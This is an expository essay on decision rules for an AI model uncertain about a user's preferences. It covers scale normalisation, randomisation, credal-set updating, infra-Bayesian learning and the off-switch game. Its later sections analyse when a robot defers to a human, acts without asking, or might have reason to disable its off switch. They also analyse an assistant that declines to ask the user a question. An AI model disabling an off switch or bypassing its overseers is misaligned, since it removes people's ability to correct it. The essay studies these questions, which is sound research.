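A hypothesis affects an expected utility calculation only through the product of its probability and its scale. Doubling the scale of hypothesis 3 gives the same ranking as keeping its scale and changing the probabilities from a third each to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. So the one firm fact in the records, that the user wants a brief reply in a third of cases, doesn't settle how much weight those cases should get, because the weight also depends on how much she minds not getting a brief reply.

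The rules fall into four groups according to what they need.

| Rule | Common units | Common levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity across all the utility functions | No | No |
| Expected utility, maximality, E-admissibility, minimax regret | Yes | No |
| Worst utility, middle utility | No | Yes |
| Choquet, maxmin, alpha-maxmin, smooth and penalty rules, interval dominance | Yes | Yes |

Interval dominance belongs in the last row because it compares the highest value of one act with the lowest value of another, and the two can occur under different splits. After the shift of 6, the plain reply's expected utility ranges from 3 to 7, and no reply has a minimum above 5.33. Interval dominance therefore no longer rejects the plain reply, but maximality and E-admissibility still do.

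If the assistant has no information about the probabilities, its credal set contains every distribution, and maximality and E-admissibility don't need common units either. Rescaling a hypothesis's utility function has the same effect as changing that hypothesis's probability, and the set already contains every distribution such a change could produce.

### Finding a common scale

Philosophers face the same problem with moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which ethical theory is right. The leading proposal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, treats theories the way expected utility treats states of the world. Each theory scores the available actions, and the agent weights those scores by its credence, or degree of belief, in the theory.

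Szabo and colleagues give the example of a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. The left-hand room has four residents, and there is an even chance that they are still inside. A utilitarian theory gives −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. A theory on which the robot has an absolute duty to save the person it can see gives −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right. The robot has 99% credence in the first theory and 1% in the second. Weighted by credence, the left room scores −100.99 and the right −11.98, so the robot chooses the right room, following the theory in which it has only 1% credence. This problem is known in the literature as fanaticism.

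Comparing worst scores doesn't help. The worst score is −10,000 for the left room and −1,000 for the right, regardless of the credence in each theory. Szabo and colleagues propose a weighted median, among other rules. With 99% of the weight on the utilitarian theory, the medians are the utilitarian scores, and the robot goes left. The median also gives no theory extra influence for using large numbers. But if a theory with 1% credence is right that far more is at stake, the median does not reflect this. Much of the dispute is about whether that is a fault.

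They assume that the theories' scores are already on one scale, and argue that differences in magnitude cannot simply be "normalised away". Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assume instead that nobody knows how the scales of different theories compare. Their principle of proportional say is that a theory's influence should depend on credence in it and not on the size of its numbers. One way to apply this principle is to normalise the scales before averaging.

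The simplest normalisation gives the worst option 0 and the best option 1 under every hypothesis. The letter's utilities already have this form, except that the best reply in each column has 10 instead of 1. This normalisation assumes that the user cares equally about getting her favourite reply under each hypothesis.

Normalising over the menu also makes the result depend on which replies are available, which doesn't normally happen with expected utility. Suppose the solicitor's letter becomes available, with a utility of 14 if she wants a formal reply and 0 otherwise. We multiply that column by 10/14 to bring its maximum back to 10. With the even split, the formal reply's expected utility then falls from 4 to 3.05 and the friendly reply's falls only to 3.81, so the friendly reply is best and the formal one ranks below the brief one. On the original scale, the solicitor's letter would have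 been best, at 4.67.

Ecoffet and Lehman use a version based on variance, which philosophers had defended for single decisions. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of action *a* under theory *i*, μᵢ the average over actions and σᵢ their standard deviation, the agent chooses the action with the highest

Σ *C*ᵢ · (*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ, summed over all theories *i*,

where *C*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i*. The division removes any difference in units. The averages μᵢ have no effect on the choice, for the same reason that shifts don't affect expected utility.

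For the letter, the standard deviation is 4.21 under hypothesis 1 and 3.74 under the other two, so normalising reduces the influence of hypothesis 1 by about a tenth. Formal and friendly still tie for first place with the even split. Under maxmin, the averages do matter, because subtracting them sets the utility levels that the rule compares across hypotheses. This assumes that a random reply is equally good for the user whichever hypothesis is true. Brief still comes first on that assumption, but its lead over plain almost disappears (−0.1381 against −0.1387).

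Both normalisations treat the stakes as equal even when they differ. A user might find a formal reply slightly better than the others, with utilities of 5.1 and 5, or she might find it essential, with utilities of 10 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, the scores are identical in both cases. The hypothesis would have no influence if she were indifferent, but even the slightest preference gives it as much influence as the strongest would.

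Ecoffet and Lehman's own version reduces this problem by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets. A theory then has more influence in situations where the stakes are higher than usual by that theory's measure. A designer could normalise over a year of the user's letters, which would keep the difference between a routine letter and an important one, but would still assume that a user who likes formality cares as much over the year as one who likes warmth.

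One might instead treat the scale as unknown and choose cautiously. Suppose a survey has fixed the probabilities at a third each, and a point under hypothesis 3 is worth between half and twice a point under the other two. Measured in points of hypotheses 1 and 2, the formal reply is worth at least 3.67, brief exactly 3.33, and friendly and plain at least 2.33 each, so maxmin selects formal. Measured in points of hypothesis 3, the friendly reply is worth at least 3.67 and the formal one at least 2.33, so maxmin selects friendly. Changing only the unit therefore changes maxmin's choice. E-admissibility permits both replies whichever unit is used, since formal is best if a point under hypothesis 3 is worth at most one point under the others, and friendly is best if it is worth at least one.

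Preferences have an advantage over ethical theories here, because the hypotheses all describe one person, and much about her is probably the same under each. If each of two outcomes has the same value under every hypothesis, together they fix the unit and the zero point. A designer might assume that an unanswered letter is equally bad for her under every hypothesis, and that an hour of her time is always worth the same. The two fixed thresholds in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* serve a similar purpose, and Whitfill and Slocum's data on what people would pay also supply a shared unit. Such an anchor is an assumption about the user, and it may be false (a person who likes long friendly letters may care less about saving time). But it can at least be examined, whereas the usual alternative is to make some such assumption without noticing.

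### Tossing a coin between replies

Even with an agreed scale, the value of a random choice depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the assistant flips a fair coin and sends a formal reply on heads and a friendly one on tails. If it first averages over the coin within each hypothesis, the toss has utilities of 0, 6 and 6, the same as the letter halfway between the two. It therefore has the same Choquet value of 4, which is higher than the brief reply's 3.33. If the assistant first calculates the Choquet value of each reply and then averages over the coin, the toss is worth 1.33, because the formal and friendly replies are worth 1.33 each.

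In 1961, Howard Raiffa used the first calculation to argue against Ellsberg. If an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whatever colour is drawn, the chance of having bet on it is exactly 1/2, so the person has no reason to pay extra for an urn with known proportions.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing of the coin matters. If it lands after the draw, nothing ambiguous remains to be settled. If it lands before, the person is left holding an ordinary ambiguous bet on one colour. The standard framework treats the two cases as equally good by assumption, in an axiom called reversal of order. Saito replaces it with a weaker axiom and derives a rule that mixes the two calculations:

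value = δ · (lowest expected utility of the toss as a whole) + (1 − δ) · (average of the results' own lowest expected utilities).

For the letter this is 4δ + 1.33(1 − δ), so the toss beats a brief reply if δ is above 0.75. Saito cites an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which people differed widely on this point. Of 35 subjects who liked a coin tossed after the draw, 17 were neutral about one tossed before it, while some of the others liked it and some disliked it.

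In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument once someone explains it. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and some could also have a third party toss a coin after the draw to choose between green and yellow. The toss wins with probability 50% and white with 49%, so white is the worse choice when the toss is available. Some subjects also watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other explaining that the chance of winning is still unknown after the coin lands.

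| Share betting on white | No videos | Both videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss not on offer | 45% | 58% |
| Coin toss on offer | 37% | 23% |

The changes within each row are statistically weak. The gap between 58% and 23% is clear, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. They told subjects who weren't offered a coin toss to imagine one, and many still preferred the known urn. When the toss was offered, 55% of those who had seen both videos took it. People seem to find the hedge much more attractive when somebody else will carry it out.

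Uncertainty about a utility function gives an extra reason to average within each hypothesis first. By definition, an outcome with a utility of 6 is exactly as good for the user as a fair toss between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 2. If she wants a formal reply, she would therefore rate the toss as highly as a letter halfway between formal and friendly, and the same holds under the other two hypotheses. An assistant that values the halfway letter at 4 and the toss at 1.33 ranks one above the other, although the user would rate them equally under every hypothesis about her preferences. Before the coin lands, 4 therefore seems the right value for the toss. Whether the assistant would still send the reply that the coin selects is a separate question.

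Van Oosten and Wang discuss the related question of whether to deal with risk or ambiguity first. Evaluate-then-aggregate rules, such as maxmin, deal with risk first. The toss has an expected utility of 4 under every split, so caution about the split cannot lower its value.

Aggregate-then-evaluate rules, such as the Choquet rule, first turn the act into a single distribution. Van Oosten and Wang argue for them partly because they require less. In Ellsberg's urn with 60 balls of unknown colour, an evaluate-then-aggregate rule has to evaluate a bet on blue for 61 possible compositions, while an aggregate-then-evaluate rule needs only one number for the chance of winning, say 0.25. A person can then apply any attitude to risk she likes. If the bet pays $6 and she goes by expected value, it is worth $1.50 to her and she prefers it to a sure $1. If her utility is the square root of money, the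 bet has an expected utility of about 0.61, compared with 1 for the sure dollar, so she prefers the dollar.

To value the coin toss, a rule of the second kind needs the capacity of a match, meaning that the coin lands heads and she wants a formal reply, or it lands tails and she wants a friendly one. The toss yields at least 2 if she wants either kind of reply, and 10 if there is a match, so its value is 2 · 2/3 + 8 · ν(match). This is 1.33 if ν(match) = 0 and 4 if ν(match) = 1/3.

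A capacity of 0 makes sense only if the coin could depend on her preferences in a way that made it always come up wrong. The assistant tosses the coin after her preferences have formed and has no reason to suspect such a dependence, so every distribution it takes seriously gives a match a probability of 1/3. Van Oosten and Wang require a capacity to equal the known probability for any event the person treats as unambiguous. The designer would have to list a match explicitly as one of those events, because a list of only the coin and the known third doesn't include it.

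Including the coin among the uncertain facts can break the agreement between Choquet and maxmin. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the Choquet version of their rule is also a worst-case (maxmin) rule over a set of distributions exactly when the capacity is convex. If we take the lowest probabilities for the coin and the hypotheses together, the capacity is no longer convex. "A match" and "heads, and she wants formal or friendly" each have a lowest probability of 1/3. The lowest probability that at least one occurs is also 1/3, and the lowest probability that both occur is 0, but convexity requires these last two to total at least 2/3. It is simpler to average over the coin within each hypothesis before applying either rule.

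The toss also brings maxmin closer to expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a general result that if a person can randomize and commit herself to the outcome, her choices under any of the usual models of ambiguity aversion are consistent with maximizing expected utility for some prior. For the letter, the toss has the highest maxmin value of any random mixture of the four replies, and it also maximizes expected utility if the assistant's prior is the even split.

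But the best odds for the coin depend on the scale. After the shift of 6 under hypothesis 3, the best odds under maxmin are no longer even. They are 7/8 for a formal reply and 1/8 for a friendly one, which makes the expected utility 6 under every split. A fair toss is also better than a brief reply under minimax regret, because its highest expected regret is 6 and the brief reply's is 6.67. The shift changes neither figure.

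## Learning, asking questions and deferring to the human

Until now nobody could reach the user, so the assistant had to choose a reply on the evidence it had. Suppose it can now ask her a question before replying. If it maximizes expected utility, a question that takes no time or effort can never make it worse off in expectation, because it can ignore the answer and do what it would have done without asking. An assistant with a credal set may have a reason not to ask.

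### Updating a credal set

The usual way to learn with a credal set is to update each distribution in it separately by Bayes' rule. If *C* is the set and *E* is what the assistant has learned, the new set contains *p*(· | *E*) for every *p* in *C* that gives *E* a positive probability.

In the letter example, the set contains the distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), where λ is the probability that the user wants a formal reply. If she says that she doesn't want a friendly one, hypothesis 3 drops out and the probability that she wants a brief reply becomes

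(1/3) / (1/3 + λ).

This is 1 if λ = 0 and 1/3 if λ = 2/3. The records had fixed only one probability, the 1/3 for a brief reply, and her answer widened it to a range from 1/3 to 1.

Here the opposite answer would at least have been informative, since "friendly" rules out a brief reply. In cases of dilation, a probability becomes less precise whatever the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant knows that a user wants either formal or friendly replies but has no idea which. She once chose the one she wanted on a settings page that listed the two in random order, and the log records only whether she clicked the top or the bottom option. Before the assistant reads the log, the probability that "formal" was on top is exactly 1/2. If she clicked the top option, "formal" was on top only if she wants formal replies, and that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if she clicked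 the bottom option, since "formal" was then on top only if she wants friendly replies.

An assistant that uses maxmin can lose money this way. A bet that pays 10 if "formal" was on top is worth 5 to the assistant before it reads the log and 0 afterwards, whatever the log contains. The assistant would buy the bet for 4, read the log, and then sell the bet for 1, a guaranteed loss of 3.

Someone who knew which kind of reply the user wanted could infer the exact order of the options from the position of her click. Treating the position as uninformative, and so keeping the probability at 1/2, amounts to assuming that she is equally likely to want either kind of reply, which is the same even split as before.

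Learning is simpler for an assistant that has a feasible set and no probabilities. If an answer only rules out some hypotheses, the worst utility of any act over the remaining ones is at least as high as before. An assistant that ranks acts by their worst utility therefore never loses by asking such a question. This guarantee can fail when some probabilities are known and others aren't.

### A question worth refusing

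Suppose the assistant has two new drafts. Draft *f* suits a user who wants a brief or a friendly reply, and draft *g* suits one who wants a formal or a friendly reply.

| Draft | 1: brief | 2: formal | 3: friendly | Lowest expected utility now | After she says "not friendly" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *f* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| *g* | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 0 |

These are Ellsberg's bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so if the assistant doesn't ask, it sends *g*, whose chance of success is known.

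The assistant can also ask, without losing any value, whether she wants a friendly reply. If she does, the drafts are equally good. If she doesn't, *f* is worth at least 3.33, because the probability that she wants a brief reply is at least 1/3. Draft *g* may be worth nothing, because that probability could be as high as 1. The assistant would then send *f*.

An assistant that foresees this knows that asking amounts to choosing *f*, which is now worth 3.33. Sending *g* without asking is worth 6.67, so the assistant doesn't ask. It would even accept a loss of up to 3.33 points to avoid hearing the answer.

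The assistant changes its mind because her answer changes the worst case for *g*. If she doesn't want a friendly reply, *g* does worst when λ = 0, which means that all the unexplained cases call for friendly replies. *g* succeeds in all those cases, and the assistant counts these successes before it asks but not after she answers.

Many questions have no such penalty. If her answer reveals which hypothesis is true, the assistant can always send a draft worth 10, so asking is worth 10. Asking whether she wants a brief reply is also worth 10 here, since the assistant can send *f* if she does and *g* if she doesn't. The Choquet rule gives the same values as maxmin throughout, provided the assistant uses the lowest updated probabilities as its new capacity.

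### Is it irrational to refuse?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use behaviour of this kind to argue against ambiguity aversion in general. They say that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. In their view, a person who notices this should reconsider her choices in Ellsberg's experiment.

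The conflict arises because Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle. Savage said that *f* is better than *g* given *E* if *f* is better when both acts yield the same result outside *E*. Which of the two drafts is better depends on that shared result. Draft *g* is better if the shared result is 10 (6.67 against 3.33), and *f* is better if it is 0 (3.33 against 0).

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply from the same year, Siniscalchi explains that a person who makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up some dynamic consistency or some consequentialism. Dynamic consistency means sticking to the plan judged best before new information arrived. Consequentialism, in the economists' sense, means that a later choice depends only on what can still happen. Together the two properties are equivalent to Savage's way of updating plus the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate.

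Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and relies on foresight. The person predicts what she will later choose and picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. On this account, asking also takes away the ability to commit, so declining to ask doesn't show a dislike of information. If the assistant could bind itself now to send *g* whatever the answer, asking would be worth 6.67, the same as not asking. More generally, free information can't hurt someone who can commit, since she can commit to ignoring it.

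In the example so far, the answer is useless anyway, because a user who wants a friendly reply is equally happy with either draft. Siniscalchi also considers a version in which it is useful. Suppose *g* yields 0 instead of 10 if she wants a friendly reply. Without the question, the assistant does best by sending *f*, with a value of 3.33. If it can ask the question and commit to a plan, it can send *f* if she wants a friendly reply and *g* otherwise, which raises the value to 6.67. If it can ask but not commit, it would end up sending *f* in both cases, so the value would be 3.33 and it would gain nothing by asking.

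Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people may want to commit themselves to not smoking, because addiction is a physical fact. They argue that a model of uncertainty is different because a person can change it if she dislikes where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that if she has thought her preferences over and kept them, calling them inconsistent only expresses the critic's own taste for consistency. This is a fair defence of a person but a weaker one of a machine, because a designer who sees that an updating rule makes the assistant refuse to ask harmless questions can replace the rule, or commit the assistant to a whole policy before any answers arrive.

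### Other ways of updating

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both properties by requiring a person's credal set to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if any probabilities it allows for the possible answers can occur together with any probabilities it allows given each answer.

The assistant's set is not rectangular for the question about friendly replies. The probability of "not friendly" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and given that answer the probability of "brief" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. If the two are combined freely, the overall probability of "brief" can be anything from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, *g* is worth 0 and *f* is worth 3.33 even before the question, so the assistant plans to send *f* and has no reason not to ask. But it no longer uses the fact that "brief" has a known probability of 1/3, and it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice. Siniscalchi says the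 approach is popular in applications but necessarily limits the attitudes to ambiguity it can represent.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the question. The original set is already rectangular for the question of whether she wants a brief reply, because the probability of "brief" is fixed at 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can be split in any way. A designer can therefore check for rectangularity to see which questions are safe to ask.

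Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. In the version of their rule that Siniscalchi describes, the update depends on the plan the person made:

1. Find the distributions in the original set under which the plan was best. For draft *g*, these are the ones with λ of at least 1/3.
2. Find the lowest expected utility that the plan has under any of them, given the new information. After "not friendly", this is 5.
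3. Update every distribution in the original set that gives the plan at least this much, and discard the others.

The assistant again keeps the distributions with λ of at least 1/3. Draft *g* is then worth at least 5 and draft *f* at least 3.33, so the assistant continues with *g*.

Sunk costs can now affect the assistant's choices. Suppose that, for a user who wants a friendly reply, the drafts are worth 0 unless the assistant first spends some effort on a personal touch. If the effort lowers the payoff by 3, the best plan is to make it and send *g*, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 for skipping it and sending *f*. If the effort lowers the payoff by 4, skipping it is better. Once the user has said "not friendly", the personal touch is irrelevant and any effort has already been spent, but the assistant still sends *g* if it made the effort and *f* if it didn't. Al-Najjar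 and Weinstein object to an example with this structure. Siniscalchi sees nothing inconsistent in it, but he shares some of their unease, because a person can receive the same information in two problems and perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

### Turning down a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for everything. His argument uses two bets on some uncertain statement, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

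- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

A person must decide whether to accept bet A and, immediately afterwards, whether to accept bet B. She knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Accepting both bets earns her $5 for certain, so it makes no sense to reject both. If she assigned a single probability to rain, she would never reject both, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

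Suppose instead that her probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Under rules like Levi's, she may reject A, since some probabilities in the range count against it, and then reject B for the same reason. The two changes to the letter template had the same structure as A and B, and the assistant refused them one at a time.

Elga considers several repairs. She could value bets at the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she has the exact betting odds that the range was supposed to avoid. She could narrow her range to between 60% and 80% when she rejects A, which would lead her to accept B. But her opinion about the weather would then change without any evidence about the weather. (An assistant that did this would become more confident that the user likes formality just because it had sent her a formal letter.)

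She could also plan to accept B if she rejects A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies that when she is offered B, accepting or rejecting it has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her A. Since she cares only about those consequences, her earlier choice can't be a reason to accept B.

Levi accepted that a rational person might reject both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same distribution for two separate choices. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

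A person who follows maxmin with foresight, for example, accepts A and then B. Alone, A has a lowest expected value of −$5 and B of −$7.50, so she would reject both if she considered them separately. But she can foresee that once she holds A, adding B will turn a possible loss into a sure $5. Elga had included a worst-case rule of this type among those that permit rejecting both, and *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) begins with that passage.

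Foresight therefore helps maxmin with the two bets, but it also leads the assistant to refuse the question. Choosing a whole policy in advance gives a good result in both cases, $5 for the bets and 6.67 for the letter. Elga objects that a person needs a reason to keep to a plan when the time comes, but a program can run the policy its designer chose. The designer still has to decide whether it is right to judge the policy from the earlier standpoint. It probably is if the assistant will write many letters, because *g* then succeeds in two thirds of them whatever the split.

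### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds this earlier standpoint into the update. They developed it for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true description of their environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain and test the update in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

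Each member of the agent's set is a distribution *p* with a scale factor *c* and an offset *b*. It gives an act the value *c* · EU*ₚ* + *b*, and the agent goes by the lowest value in the set. At the start, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0. When the agent learns *E*, it cuts *p* down to the hypotheses in *E* without dividing by their total probability. It then adds to *b* what its plan would have yielded in the cases that *E* rules out:

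new *b* = *b* + *c* · Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all hypotheses *s* outside *E*.

A last step rescales everything so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1.

After the user says "not friendly", each distribution keeps its weights of 1/3 on "brief" and λ on "formal" and gains an offset of 10 · (2/3 − λ). The rescaling changes nothing in this case, and the values are:

- Draft *f*: 10/3 + 10 · (2/3 − λ) = 10 − 10λ, which is at least 3.33.
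- Draft *g*: 10λ + 10 · (2/3 − λ) = 6.67.

These are the same as before the question, so the assistant still sends *g* and has no reason to refuse. The offset is largest at λ = 0, where ordinary updating made *g* look worthless. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, this one violates consequentialism, because the choice depends on what would have happened if she had wanted a friendly reply.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple repeated choices. With a single member in its set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems. In another test, it chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average reward of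 at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents chose the first lever because of their priors, though one with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

Their most informative test also has two levers, one that gives a reward with probability 0.7 and one that gives it with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever sometimes causes a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 points, and in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which lever is better but none for whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always choose the lever with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

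| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses caused by a very bad prior, but did no better than a Bayesian agent with a good one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times as high. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the designer's prior might be, and the test covers only priors that are correct or extremely wrong.

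The ambiguity in these tests is about the environment. The agent sees its reward after each pull, whereas an assistant often never learns how satisfied the user was. Aryal and colleagues also leave planning over several steps for later work, so the tests include nothing like the refused question.

### The off-switch game

So far the user has only supplied information, and the assistant has made the choice. It can also leave the choice to her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has an action in mind but doesn't know its utility *u* to the human. The robot has three options:

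- It can act at once, which yields *u*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *u*, or switches it off, for 0.

If the human never makes mistakes, she allows the action exactly when *u* is positive. Deferring then yields the larger of *u* and 0, so under every hypothesis it is at least as good as both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that maximizes expected utility never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better if it thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

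The result holds for any monotone rule, even one that doesn't use probabilities. A rule is monotone if it never ranks one act below another when the first is at least as good under every hypothesis. Choquet, maxmin, the smooth model and the penalty rules are all monotone, so a robot using any of them can accept the human's decision. The assistant refused the question because, after hearing the answer, it would choose badly by its own earlier standards. This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game, because the human makes the choice and her standards don't change.

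### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose now that the action is worth either 10 or −10 and that the human misjudges it one time in ten. If the action is good, deferring yields 0.9 · 10 = 9 on average. If it is bad, she allows it one time in ten, so deferring yields 0.1 · (−10) = −1 on average. In the table, ν is the robot's capacity for the event that the action is good.

| Option | If good | If bad | Choquet value | Highest regret |
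| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 10 | −10 | 20ν − 10 | 10 |
| Defer | 9 | −1 | 10ν − 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that uses maxmin and has no probabilities does nothing, since the worst result is −10 for acting, −1 for deferring and 0 for doing nothing. It would still do nothing if the human made only one mistake in a million, because the worst result of deferring would still be slightly below 0. A robot that uses minimax regret defers.

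A robot that uses the Choquet rule defers if ν is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1 it does nothing, and above 0.9 it acts. A Bayesian robot has the same thresholds for its probability that the action is good, because no option does better when the action is bad than when it is good, so none can hedge another. The rules differ in which number they compare with the thresholds. If the evidence supports any probability from 0.3 to 0.95, a cautious robot uses the lowest value, 0.3, and defers, while a Bayesian robot that settled on 0.95 would act. If the range is 0.05 to 0.95, the cautious robot uses 0.05 and does nothing, without asking the human.

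Maxmin's choice again depends on utility levels. Suppose the action is good only in an emergency that leaves the human 20 points worse off whatever the robot does. The utilities in the "good" column become −10, −11 and −20, and maxmin now selects acting without asking.

The human may also be better at spotting good actions than bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for a robot with ordinary probabilities:

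value of deferring = *p*⁺ · *r*⁺ · *e*⁺ + *p*⁻ · (1 − *r*⁻) · *e*⁻,

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, *e*⁺ and *e*⁻ are its average utilities in those cases, and *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the chances that the human judges it correctly. If she still approves 90% of good actions but catches only half of the bad ones, as might happen if the robot hand merely looks as though it has grasped the ball, deferring yields 9 or −5. A robot that uses the Choquet rule then defers only if ν is between about 0.36 and 0.83.

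Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the human allows an action of utility *u* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/β)) and a higher β means more mistakes. Someone who errs one time in ten at stakes of 10 would err about 45% of the time at stakes of 1, and the robot should then defer only if ν is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, they show that the gain from deferring over its best other option is

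σ² · (average slope of the human's approval curve) − |*m*| · (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her approval depends strongly on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot shouldn't always defer. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

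In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Widening a credal set only to make the assistant ask more often would presumably make the assistant less useful too. They also note that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

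### Bounded rationality and incomparable options

In the original game, the robot's belief about *u* is simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the robot learns it. The human first sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, with a measure of its uncertainty, and then decides whether to carry out a new proposal, keep to the status quo, or defer to her. They prove results for four cases:

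| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human makes no mistakes | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human chooses with random errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the sizes of both |

If communication has a cost, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred, which follows from the theorem because such a robot behaves as though it were certain. Three other robots that kept some measure of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though some used cruder approximations. They conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also treat any failure to defer as disabling the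 off switch. This is a strong reading, because a robot can go ahead without asking and still leave the switch working.

The paper then allows for options that the human can't compare. In one version, she can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by no more than a fixed amount, so she selects both. Deferring then yields a pair of utilities, each with a small penalty, instead of a single number. A cautious robot defers only if the lower of the two expected values is at least as high as the best it can do alone, while a more permissive robot requires this only of the higher value. If the robot knows her utilities and they are too close for her to tell apart, deferring is always worse than acting on that knowledge.

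In another version, the human has several utility functions at once, and the robot ranks one option above another only when all of them agree. The results are nearly the same as in the table, except that the robot may be unable to rank deferring to an error-free human against an alternative, though deferring is never worse. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a robot to defer more often, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it.

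In all these models the robot starts from a single prior, which the human also knows. The researchers admit that this is unlikely in practice and want to study how the results depend on it.

Training data can make the human look less reliable than she is, because developers usually give people no way to say that they can't choose between two answers. In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable answers will appear to make errors, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. If the robot inferred from this that she is wrong half the time, deferring on an action worth 10 or −10 would yield 5 or −5, and no value of ν would make deferring better than both alternatives. The robot would stop consulting her even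 about actions on which she has a clear preference. If she could say that she can't choose, those cases wouldn't count as errors.

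## Caution toward uncertain rewards in machine learning

A system that learns a reward function and then optimises for it usually has to choose among many possible outputs by itself, whereas the robot in the off-switch game had only one action to consider and could leave the decision to a person. Researchers have used several rules to make such systems cautious about the reward, and usually call this pessimism, robustness or risk sensitivity. Economists had already derived most of these rules from conditions on preferences.

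### Early work on unknown rewards

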